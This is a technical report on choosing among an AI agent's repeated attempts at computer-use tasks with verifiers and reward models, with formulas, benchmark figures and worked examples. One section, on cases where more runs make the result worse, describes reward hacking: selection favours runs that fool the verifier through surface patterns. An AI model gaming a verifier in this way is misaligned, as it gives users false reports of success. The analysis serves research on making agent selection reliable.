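# Choosing among an AI agent's repeated attempts with learned verifiers and reward models

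## Agents, repeated runs and verifiers

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act. A computer-use agent operates a desktop or phone through its ordinary interface, by looking at the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling. If it fails a task on the first attempt, it will often succeed on the second, even though neither the task nor the model has changed. Developers can therefore raise the success rate without retraining the agent by having it attempt the task several times, using a second model to judge the attempts, and keeping the one ranked best. The gain depends on the number of attempts and the judge's accuracy, and the central question is how much each contributes.

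### What happens in a run

A run is one complete attempt at a task, beginning from the task's starting state. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a desktop environment that follows the usual pattern. The agent receives the user's instruction and a screenshot, sometimes with a text listing of the elements on the screen. It replies with a line of code, such as a click at certain pixel coordinates or a key combination. The environment executes that code on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and returns a new screenshot. This loop repeats until the agent outputs DONE to declare that it has finished, outputs FAIL because it considers the task impossible, or reaches a step limit. The limit was 15 steps in the first experiments; later work often allows 100. Phone agents follow the same loop with taps and swipes, and terminal agents with typed commands.

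A recorded run, which many papers call a trajectory, is the log of an agent's observations and actions. It is usually the main evidence a judge has.

### Why the same agent succeeds and then fails

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs per OSWorld task for an agent built on GPT-5. At least one run succeeded on about 78% of the tasks, but all ten succeeded on only about 36%, so about 42% of the tasks had both successful and failed runs. Coding agents are similarly inconsistent. In *AgentLens* (2026), one agent attempted 32 scenarios five times each. It always passed 15, always failed one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

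Sampling is an obvious possible cause of the differences between runs. A language model normally draws each piece of its output at random from a probability distribution, so two runs can differ from the first click. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed this randomness from three smaller open models. Two became more consistent and the third, a Qwen model, became less so. None became reliable. Without the randomness, UI-TARS-1.5 succeeded on 29.0% of runs but solved only 20.5% of tasks in all three attempts.

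Some of the remaining variation between runs comes from the computer. In *Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025) point to pop-ups and delays, and to small mistakes that accumulate over dozens of steps. But resetting the environment to the same state before every run does not guarantee similar results. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business web software, the same agent's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 despite these resets.

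Vague instructions also lower success rates. When the reliability researchers rewrote the OSWorld instructions to spell out what the checking script tested for, the GPT-5 agent's average success rate rose from 57.6% to 68.1%, and the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Some of the failed runs before the rewrite had therefore followed a reasonable reading of an unclear request. This makes selection harder, because a judge that sees only the unclear request has to guess what it means, just as the agent did.

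### Two benchmarks and their checkers

Most of the evidence on selection comes from two benchmarks, OSWorld for desktops and AndroidWorld for phones. Both measure success with a benchmark checker, a script written by hand for the task.

OSWorld has 369 tasks on the Ubuntu operating system, in programs such as Chrome, the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP. Most evaluations run only 361 of them, because eight tasks depend on Google Drive and often break during set-up. XLANG Lab permits this omission on the benchmark's official site, *OSWorld*. Before a run, a configuration file restores the virtual machine to a saved state and opens the relevant files. After the run, one function fetches the evidence and another compares it with the expected result. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, for example, the first function fetches the browser's cookie data and the second checks whether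 any of Amazon's cookies remain. Xie and colleagues needed 134 evaluation functions for the full set. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent succeeds at these only by outputting FAIL. The best model they tested for the original paper, in April 2024, completed 12.24% of the tasks. By August 2026 the top system had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official ranking.

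*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) did the equivalent for phones, with 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulated Pixel 6. Each task is a template filled with names, dates and amounts generated from a random seed, so one task can have a very large number of versions. The checkers mostly read the phone's storage. For example, if the task is to send a text, the checker searches the messaging database for the recipient's number and the message. Where reading the storage is impractical, the checker examines the elements on the screen.

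These scripts check only the final state, not the steps the agent took. They also make mistakes. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld task by task and found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks. One checker for a car-hire search requires a pick-up time of noon, which the instruction never mentions. Another, for a request to zoom out a little, passes any reduction, including one that leaves the spreadsheet too small to read. Researchers measure the accuracy of judging models against these scripts, so a model that judges such a run correctly may be marked wrong.

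### Requests that come without a checker

An ordinary user's request doesn't come with a script to check whether the agent succeeded. To write one, somebody must know in advance what the right final state is and where the software stores it. Xie and colleagues put the average time to write and examine one OSWorld evaluation at about two hours for a graduate student, while the median time for a person to do the task itself was 112 seconds. Nobody would spend two hours to check a single run. Rawles and colleagues also note that real software, unlike a game, gives no signal when the user has got what they wanted.

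Scripts also cannot check some results. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a successor to OSWorld, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It scores most of its checkpoints with code, but its builders left 11.53% of the total score to a model's judgement, even though they had designed the tasks and had full access to the environment. The model judges questions such as whether an email suits its context.

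A verifier is a model, or a system of several models, that judges whether a run completed the task, typically from the instruction and the recorded run. Some verifiers are general-purpose models prompted for a verdict. Others are trained on runs whose outcomes a checker has already determined. A verifier is called an outcome reward model if it gives the whole run one score or verdict, and a process reward model if it scores individual steps.

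The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, where a developer uses the verifier's scores to train the agent. This changes the agent and may teach it to exploit the verifier's errors. This report covers selection at run time, which uses the scores only to choose which finished run to keep and leaves the agent unchanged.

### Five tasks, four runs each

An invented example defines the remaining terms. An agent attempts five tasks four times each. Each cell shows the run's true outcome, followed by the verifier's score between 0 and 1. The verifier accepts runs that score 0.5 or more, and it is wrong about two of the 20.

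| Task | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: rename a file | success, 0.90 | success, 0.80 | success, 0.95 | success, 0.70 |
| B: add a calendar event | failure, 0.60 (error) | success, 0.90 | failure, 0.20 | success, 0.80 |
| C: merge two spreadsheets | failure, 0.20 | failure, 0.40 | success, 0.30 (error) | failure, 0.10 |
| D: change a browser setting | failure, 0.10 | success, 0.80 | failure, 0.30 | failure, 0.20 |
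| E: edit a video | failure, 0.20 | failure, 0.10 | failure, 0.30 | failure, 0.40 |

Eight of the 20 runs succeed, so the average success rate is 40%. Someone who tried each task only once could have reported anything from 20% (the first column) to 60% (the second).

Pass@N, or coverage, is the share of tasks on which at least one of N runs succeeds. Here pass@4 is four tasks out of five, or 80%. No method that merely picks among these runs can do better, because task E offers nothing worth picking. For fewer runs than the agent actually made, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use a standard estimate. If c of a task's n runs succeeded, the chance that N runs drawn from them include a success is

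$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{N}}{\binom{n}{N}}$$

and pass@N is the average of this over all tasks. In the example it goes from 40% for one run to 57% for two, 70% for three and 80% for four.

Tasks B, C and D are mixed-outcome tasks, whose runs include both a success and a failure. Selection can change the result only on these tasks. Task A succeeds whichever run the verifier selects.

The verifier's recall is the share of successful runs that it accepts, here seven of eight, or 87.5%. Its false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts, here one of twelve, or about 8%. Its precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, which is also seven of eight. Precision equals recall here only because the verifier made one error of each kind.

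The effect of those errors depends on the selection rule. Under best-of-N, the agent makes all N runs and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. With N = 4, it picks a successful run on A, B and D. Its mistake on B does no harm because a successful run scored higher. On C, it scores a failed run above the only successful one, so the task fails. This raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, half of the possible improvement to 80%.

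With early stopping, an agent makes runs one after another and keeps the first that the verifier accepts. *VerifiAgent* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2025) applied this to reasoning questions with a prompted verifier. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 74.0% with an average of 1.5 samples per question, slightly above the 73.5% from a majority vote over ten. In the five-task example, early stopping does worse. It uses 12 runs instead of 20, but it stops at the false success on B and finds no acceptable run on C, so it solves two of the five tasks. This 40% success rate is no better than that of the average single run, even though the verifier judged 18 of the 20 runs correctly.

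The example is unfavorable because both errors fall on mixed-outcome tasks. If the verifier had instead rejected one good run on A and accepted one bad run on E, its recall, false-positive rate and precision would be the same, but both rules would reach the full 80%. A user would still be harmed by receiving a failed video edit that the verifier had approved.

All of this assumes that the runs do not interfere with one another. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, object to pass@N for computer-use agents on this ground. The measure comes from code generation, where a failed program does not affect later attempts. A computer-use agent can change the system it runs on, so four attempts to send a text message may send it four times. They also show that a high pass@N proves little on a benchmark with fixed starting states. A script that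 replayed recorded successful runs without looking at the screen scored 71.1% on OSWorld, against 70.6% for the model that had produced the recordings. The objection is a good reason not to use pass@N as a measure of an agent's reliability, but pass@N remains useful as an upper limit on what selection can achieve, provided that each run starts from its own copy of the system.

### Where the method came from

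Selection with a trained verifier is older than computer-use agents. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used GPT-3 family models and a set of 8,500 school-level problems. They briefly trained a generator on the problems, then had it write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. For each new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system chose the one the verifier scored highest. This improved results about as much as using a model 30 times larger.

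Cobbe and colleagues made two observations that also apply to agents. Some solutions labeled correct were false positives, because flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right number. Accuracy also rose up to about 400 sampled solutions per problem and then fell, which they attributed to the growing chance of including a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

Three years later, Brown and colleagues studied the other half of the method, generating the attempts. Coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, kept rising up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues where each attempt is a full agent run, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The projects' own unit tests can identify the working fixes, so the whole gain is usable. The mathematics problems in the study had no such tests. Between 100 and 10,000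 samples, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest accuracy gain from selecting answers by majority vote or with a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

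## How verifier errors limit what more runs can gain

The reliability of verifiers for computer-use agents falls somewhere between that of the unit tests and that of the reward models in the study by Brown and colleagues. The expected success rate with such a verifier follows from a short calculation using only the agent's success rate per run, the verifier's recall and its false-positive rate.

### The success rate of early stopping

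Suppose that every run of a task succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened in the other runs. The verifier accepts a successful run with probability $t$ (its recall) and a failed run with probability $f$ (its false-positive rate). The chance that it accepts any one run is then

$$q = pt + (1-p)f$$

Early stopping allows the agent up to $N$ runs. If the verifier rejects all of them, the agent hands in the last one.

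This can end in success in two ways. The verifier may accept a run that really did succeed. It accepts at least one of the $N$ runs with probability $1-(1-q)^N$, and the accepted run is a success with probability $pt/q$, whether it came first or ninth. Alternatively, the verifier may reject every run, which happens with probability $(1-q)^N$, even though the last one succeeded. A rejected run is a success with probability $p(1-t)/(1-q)$. Adding the two cases gives

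$$P(N) = \frac{pt}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^N\right] + \frac{p(1-t)}{1-q}(1-q)^N$$

With $N = 1$, this equals $p$, since there is only one run to choose. As $N$ grows, $(1-q)^N$ approaches zero and the success rate approaches $pt/q$, the verifier's precision on this task. If $t > f$, more runs cannot raise the success rate above this limit, and each one closes a fraction $q$ of the remaining distance to it. If $t = f$, the verdicts don't help distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones, and the success rate stays at $p$ regardless of the number of runs.

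The limit is easier to understand as odds. The odds that an accepted run succeeded are the odds for any run, $p/(1-p)$, multiplied by $t/f$, the verifier's recall divided by its false-positive rate. A verifier with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate multiplies the odds by nine.

Best-of-N gives the same success rate if the verifier only says yes or no and the system breaks ties at random. All accepted runs have the same chance of being successes, so a random one is as good as the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this by giving each candidate a random arrival time: picking at random among the accepted candidates is the same as picking whichever accepted one arrives first. (Iyengar counts a task as failed if the verifier accepts nothing, which removes the second term of the formula.)

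The two rules differ in cost. Under early stopping, run $k+1$ takes place only if the verifier has rejected the first $k$ runs, which has probability $(1-q)^k$. Summing over all the runs gives the expected number:

$$\frac{1-(1-q)^N}{q}$$

This never exceeds $1/q$, while best-of-N always uses $N$ runs. But best-of-N can do its runs in parallel, so the user may get an answer sooner.

### Worked numbers

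If an agent succeeds on half its runs and a verifier correctly judges 90% of both successes and failures, the verifier accepts half the runs ($q = 0.5$). Choosing among three runs then gives a success rate of $0.9 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.125 = 0.80$. With a verifier that is right 80% of the time, the success rate approaches 0.80 as runs are added. Three runs with the better verifier therefore match an unlimited number with the worse one. Stopping at the first accepted run, with a maximum of three, gives the same success rate with an average of 1.75 runs.

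| Success per run | Recall | False-positive rate | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 2% | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
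| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On a task where only one run in ten succeeds, the 90% verifier has a limit of 0.50. Failures are nine times as common as successes, so with a 10% false-positive rate the verifier accepts as many bad runs as good ones. Cutting that rate to 2% raises the limit to about 0.83, while raising recall from 90% to 100% instead raises it only to 0.53. False positives matter more because accepting a failure ends the search, whereas the agent makes another run after the verifier misses a success.

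In the three-run column, the same cut in false positives raises the success rate on the hard task only from 0.23 to 0.25. Even a perfect verifier would reach just 0.27, because three runs seldom include a success. The stricter verifier also increases the average number of runs used with early stopping. With a cap of ten, the average is 4.8 runs at the 10% false-positive rate and 6.3 at the 2% rate.

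A verifier can have high overall accuracy without helping to choose among runs. On the hard task, where 90% of runs fail, a verifier that rejects every run is 90% accurate.

### The version in the ProRe paper

Dai, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PRORE*, published a similar formula as Lemma 1 of their paper on a verifier for phone agents. They use one accuracy figure for successes and failures alike, so that $t$ equals that figure and $f$ is one minus it. In the notation used here, the lemma reads

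$$P(N) = \frac{pt}{q}\left[1-(1-q)^N\right] + p(1-q)^N$$

The last term is wrong for the paper's procedure. If the verifier accepts nothing, the agent submits the final run, which the proof treats as an "unfiltered trial" with success probability $p$. But the verifier has rejected that run, which makes it less likely to be a success. At $p = 0.5$ and 90% accuracy, its chance of success is 10% rather than 50%. The correct factor is $p(1-t)/(1-q)$, as in the derivation above.

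The difference is most noticeable at small $N$. With one run, the printed formula gives 0.70 in this example, although selection cannot improve on 0.50. At $p = 0.1$ with three runs, it gives 0.28, more than the 0.27 a perfect verifier would reach.

The lemma's printed formula is off by one run. The value it gives for $N$ is the correct value for $N+1$. The agent submits its last run whether or not the verifier accepts it, so the last verdict never affects the result, and a developer can save a little money by skipping it. An agent allowed $N+1$ runs therefore needs only $N$ verdicts, and its final run is unfiltered. The error doesn't change the limit for large $N$ or the lemma's claim that success rises with the verifier's accuracy once that accuracy is above 50%.

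Dai and colleagues also ran simulations based on the lemma, repeating each 50,000 times. Success rose with the number of runs and with the verifier's accuracy, and higher accuracy produced the largest absolute gains for agents that succeed on 20% to 60% of their runs. This is consistent with the corrected formula. With a 90% accurate verifier and unlimited runs, the gain peaks at 50 percentage points for an agent that succeeds on 25% of its runs, and falls to 17 points for one that succeeds on 80%. Weaker agents gain less because they produce more failures for the verifier to wrongly accept, and stronger agents gain less because they have little room to improve. Because the simulations share the lemma's assumptions, they can illustrate the formula but not test it.

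### When the verifier gives scores

Most trained verifiers produce a score rather than a yes or no, so recall and false-positive rate at a single acceptance threshold aren't enough to predict the result of best-of-N. For example, two verifiers, X and Y, might each give every run a low, middle or top score. If a middle or top score counts as acceptance, both could have 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, yet best-of-N can still give different results with X than with Y.

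| | Top score | Middle score | Low score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, successful runs | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| X, failed runs | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| Y, successful runs | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Y, failed runs | 8% | 2% | 90% |

For an agent that succeeds on half its runs, the success rates are as follows.

| Selection | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
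| Either verifier, accept or reject only | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| X, highest score | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Y, highest score | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.56 |

With many runs, at least one will probably get the top score, and the system will keep it. The result then depends on how many of the top-scoring runs are successes, which is 45 in 46 for X but only five in nine for Y. With Y, best-of-N gets worse after the fifth run. The system would do better with Y if it took any run with a middle or top score instead of preferring the top scores.

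Iyengar proves that, in general, the success rate of top-score selection approaches the precision at the very top of the score range as $N$ grows. That precision can be higher or lower than the average precision of accepted runs, and Iyengar found both cases in data from earlier studies. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Weaver, a score that combines several weak verifiers, selected correct answers 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Weaver's rate was about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. On the coding-agent benchmark SWE-bench Verified, selecting the top-scoring run beat every fixed threshold tested when there were two or more runs.

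A verifier's ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the acceptance threshold moves from strictest to most lenient. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a given task, this curve and the success rate of a single attempt exactly determine best-of-N's success rate. They note that *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) had earlier derived bounds from the score's mean squared error.

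With two runs, the whole curve matters, through the area $A$ beneath it. This area is the chance that a random success outscores a random failure, and the gain from a second run is

$$p(1-p)(2A-1)$$

With very many runs, only the far left of the curve matters, where the threshold is strictest. If $s$ is the slope of the curve at its starting point, the limit is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + 1 - p}$$

The slope is 45 for verifier X and 1.25 for Y, which gives the limits in the table. If some successes outscore every possible failure, the curve starts above zero and the limit is 1.

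Since different parts of the curve determine performance at small and large $N$, a good result with a few runs is weak evidence of what many runs would achieve. Dorner and colleagues proved that almost any early trend is compatible with eventual success rates anywhere from zero to one. They also saw this in practice when they sampled 1,000 answers to individual school-level mathematics questions and had Qwen and Llama models score them. On one question, different verifiers gave nearly the same best-of-N accuracy up to three answers and then diverged. Across the full set of questions, a 4-billion-parameter verifier matched a 32-billion-parameter one with few answers but fell behind with more.

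They also compared best-of-N with early stopping, which they call rejection sampling. If the ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases), early stopping with a suitable threshold does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts, and both approach the same limit. Any advantage depends on choosing the threshold well, and early stopping requires the agent to make its attempts one at a time.

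According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), the gain from going from $N$ to $N+1$ runs depends on how the success rate changes near the $1-1/N$ quantile of the scores. For the eleventh run, that is the 90th percentile, and for the 101st, it is the 99th. Developers who want to know whether 100 runs would help therefore need enough scored runs to measure the success rate among the top hundredth of scores.

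### When more runs make the result worse

The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw at large numbers of samples is known as over-optimization or reward hacking. It happens when the search finds attempts that score well for reasons other than being right. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-N, and notes that reward models often favor particular formatting and other surface patterns learned in training.

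On a single task, a verifier that only accepts or rejects cannot cause this decline unless it is more likely to accept a failed attempt than a successful one. For a verifier that assigns scores, Dorner and colleagues showed that the decline requires an ROC curve that is not concave. This means that over some range of scores, attempts with higher scores are less likely to be successful, as at the top of verifier Y's scale.

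Bell-shaped scores can produce such a range even though successes score higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works through this case. Let the scores of successes have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of failures $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, selection helps at first and then does harm, because the most extreme scores come from the more spread-out group. The best failure catches up with the best success at roughly

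$$N^{\star} = e^{r^2/2}, \quad \text{where } r = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

For example, suppose that successes score two points higher than failures on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the failures' scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the crossover comes at about 3,000 runs, far more than a computer-use agent would make. If their standard deviation is 2, it comes at about seven runs. The formula only roughly estimates the best number of runs, but it shows how sensitive that number is to the spread of the failures' scores.

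Several methods reduce reliance on the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies soft best-of-N, which allows settings between drawing an ordinary sample and picking the top-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* applies the reinforcement learning principle of pessimism, which assumes the worse where an estimate is uncertain. Its method is also meant to keep good answers that are only slightly unusual.

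Best-of-N also optimizes against a reward less strongly than training does. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) points out that it shifts a model's output away from its usual distribution by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Under the paper's assumptions about rewards, best-of-N therefore avoids the severe failures that training against the same reward can cause. This is somewhat reassuring for agents, which usually make only a handful of runs, but verifier Y's decline began after five, so a small $N$ does not rule out a decline.

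### Some tasks are harder, and some are never solved

The calculations so far concern one task with a fixed success rate. A benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so putting its average success rate into the formula overstates how well selection works.

Coverage, the share of problems solved in at least one attempt, limits the gain from more runs even before verifier errors do. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH competition set 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would cover 96% of them. The measured success rates imply coverage of only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Some software tasks are similarly hard. Of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, 26 were solved by none of the 175 agent systems on record.

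Verifier errors add to the shortfall. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) took 32 answers to each of 512 school-level mathematics questions and flipped some of a perfect verifier's verdicts. The small model that wrote the answers was right 20.9% of the time. With a perfect verifier, best-of-32 accuracy was 77.2%, equal to the coverage. It fell to 53.1% with 10% of the verdicts flipped and to 28.7% with 30% flipped. With half flipped, selection had no detectable effect. Given the average success rate of 20.9%, the single-task formula predicts about 70% accuracy with 10% flipped and 38% with 30% flipped. A verifier that checked only the answer's format scored 21.3%, no better than picking an answer at random.

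The formula overshoots because the limit $pt/q$ rises steeply when $p$ is small and then flattens out, so hard tasks lower the average limit more than easy tasks raise it. With the same 90% accurate verifier, the limit is 0.90 if every task has $p = 0.5$. If half the tasks have $p = 0.9$ and the other half have $p = 0.1$, the average success rate per run is still 0.5, but the average limit is only 0.74.

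If an agent can never do a task, more runs cannot produce a success, but they make it more likely that the user receives a false report of one. Each run is another chance for the verifier to accept a failure. At a 10% false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten failed runs is 65%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, an early study of verifier errors, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Its original unit tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests determined whether a program was correct. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and then fail the larger set. For several models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's accuracy.

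They then gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed the tests, and assigned 0 when no program was submitted. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though extra attempts were not penalized in themselves. When the penalty was high enough, making no attempts was best.

Their simple model of easy and hard tasks explains why the cap is so low. For Llama 3.1 8B, they set the success rate at 87% on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and at 13% on hard ones. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. Each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, with a probability of 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. A program accepted on the second attempt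 is therefore correct only 58% of the time, and one accepted on the third only 42%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. When human experts rechecked accepted solutions, they found errors more often in those for problems that had needed more attempts.

In this model, the success rate still rises with each attempt, but it doesn't account for the harm done by wrong results. Whether to stop early depends on that harm. A payment to the wrong person is worse than a badly edited holiday video, so the two tasks call for different caps on the number of attempts. A benchmark that counts only successes doesn't measure this difference.

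### Errors that repeat on the same task

The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent. But an agent often makes the same mistake in several runs, and a verifier that accepts it once will probably accept it again.

This repetition does not always lower the limit. Suppose $p$ is 0.5, recall is 90% and the average false-positive rate is 10%. If the errors are spread evenly across tasks, the limit is 0.90. Now suppose the verifier accepts every failure on one task in ten and none on the others. The limit is 1 on nine tasks and 0.47 on the tenth, for an average of 0.95. But more runs don't help on the tenth task, because the verifier accepts failures more often than successes. If that task is hard, with $p = 0.1$, its limit is 0.09.

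Wrongly rejecting successes does more harm when the rejections are concentrated on certain tasks than when they are spread evenly. Suppose the verifier rejects every success on one task in ten and accepts every success elsewhere, with a 10% false-positive rate throughout. Average recall is still 90%, but the average limit falls from 0.90 to 0.82 because every run the verifier accepts on the affected tasks is a failure.

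Iyengar shows that taking a majority vote over several verifier calls raises this limit only if it increases the ratio of the acceptance rate for successes to the acceptance rate for failures. The test data included verdicts from eight language-model judges, and at least six of them accepted each of a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to the competition mathematics problems. A vote of nine judge calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and final success hardly changed. On the science questions, the judges' disagreements were more useful. The vote cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. The gain was about half what the judges' average error rates over all the science questions would have predicted, because their accuracy varied with the difficulty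 of the question.

The attempts may also be less varied than their number suggests. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) estimated that the 256 dependent attempts per problem in one log were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems, but a majority vote chose the right answer only 45% of the time.

A verifier's error rates also depend on the agent it judges. Iyengar found that HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's wrong programs are closer to being right, so they are harder to catch. But it writes so few of them that most of its accepted programs are still correct, and Stroebl and colleagues found that accepted programs from stronger models were more often correct. For verifiers that give scores, part of the problem is using the same threshold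 for every agent. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a smaller one, but the pattern disappeared once Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model. Developers should therefore remeasure the verifier's errors when they upgrade the agent.

### Whether to improve the verifier or add runs

A verifier's accuracy sets a limit on success that no number of runs can pass, but improving the verifier does not always bring a larger gain than adding runs. In the earlier example with $p = 0.1$ and three runs, a perfect verifier would raise success from 0.23 to 0.27, while keeping the 90% verifier and making ten runs would raise it to 0.43.

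Whether to improve the verifier or add runs depends on how close the system already is to its limit. For an agent that succeeds half the time, five runs with a 90% accurate verifier are enough for nine-tenths of the possible gain. For an agent that succeeds a tenth of the time, the same verifier needs 13 runs, and the stricter one with a 2% false-positive rate needs 22. A better verifier therefore often makes extra runs more worthwhile, because it leaves more to gain from them.

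Iyengar gives a bound that is useful when the number of runs, $N$, is small. A verifier's false positives lower the success rate by at most $N$ times its average false-positive rate, compared with a verifier that has the same recall but never accepts a failure. With three runs and a 2% false-positive rate, the loss is at most six percentage points. When this product is small, false positives are a minor problem and the developer should look first at coverage and recall.

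In the coding-agent data, the best verifier threshold changes with the number of runs. Iyengar used 22 runs on each of 492 SWE-bench issues and a language model that estimated whether each patch was correct. With only one run, discarding every patch that scored below 0.5 cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some discarded patches were correct and the agent had no second attempt. A method that chose the threshold from a small labelled sample used no verifier for one run, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On issues outside that sample, it came within 0.33 points of the best choice on average, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell 2.62 points short.

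## Deciding what to repeat: whole runs or single steps

The formulas so far assume that an agent can attempt the same task several times from the same starting point. Benchmarks are built to allow this, but it often isn't possible on a user's own computer, with the user's own accounts. The alternative is a single run in which the agent proposes several actions at each step and a verifier picks one before the agent acts. The two procedures need different equipment and different verifiers, so a developer has to choose between them early.

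### Repeating whole runs

1. Save the starting state, including the files, open programs and logged-in accounts.
2. Start N copies of the machine from that saved state.
3. Give the agent the same instruction on each copy, and let it work until it declares that it has finished or reaches the step limit.
4. Record the screenshots and actions of every run.
5. Have the verifier score the recorded runs.
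6. Keep the result of the highest-scoring run and delete the other copies.

For early stopping, the developer restores one machine after each rejected run instead of starting N copies at once.

Researchers rarely have to think about step 6, because nobody needs the finished spreadsheet after the benchmark checker has run. A real user needs the changes transferred from the chosen copy to their own computer. This is easy for one edited file but harder if the task changed settings in several programs. Replacing the user's whole machine with the chosen copy would discard whatever the user did in the meantime.

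### What a task must allow

The agent needs a starting state that the developer can restore exactly. A saved virtual machine lets the developer restore everything inside the machine. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues note in *Mid-Harness* (2026) that fresh runs can be difficult outside benchmarks, where there may be no reliable way to save and reload the environment's state.

Simultaneous runs also need separate machines, because two agents on one desktop would move the same mouse and type into the same windows. *GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 48 isolated environments for its OSWorld evaluation, which gives an idea of the equipment available to a research group.

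Each run needs its own account and its own copy of the data, even if the runs are on separate machines. If five runs edit the same online document, each changes what the others find there, and the verifier may credit one run with another's work. A developer can create test accounts for this, but a user has only one real mailbox and one real bank account.

Restoring a machine also doesn't undo effects outside it, such as the repeated text messages in D'Oro and colleagues' objection to pass@N. If two runs each email a price quote to a client, the client receives both, possibly with different prices. If five runs each buy a train ticket, the user may end up paying for five tickets.

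Early stopping makes this less frequent but doesn't prevent it. With 90% recall, the verifier rejects one successful purchase in ten, and the agent then tries to buy the ticket again. In the earlier formula, a wrongly rejected success led only to an extra run. Here it means paying for another ticket, so recall matters much more than on a benchmark.

Some tasks can be split before the final step. Each run could draft the email or fill the shopping basket, and only the chosen run would send the email or place the order. The developer then needs a dependable way to recognise that final step in advance, and the verifier has to judge an unfinished task. Tasks that only look up information or edit local files mostly avoid the problem.

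### In parallel or one after another

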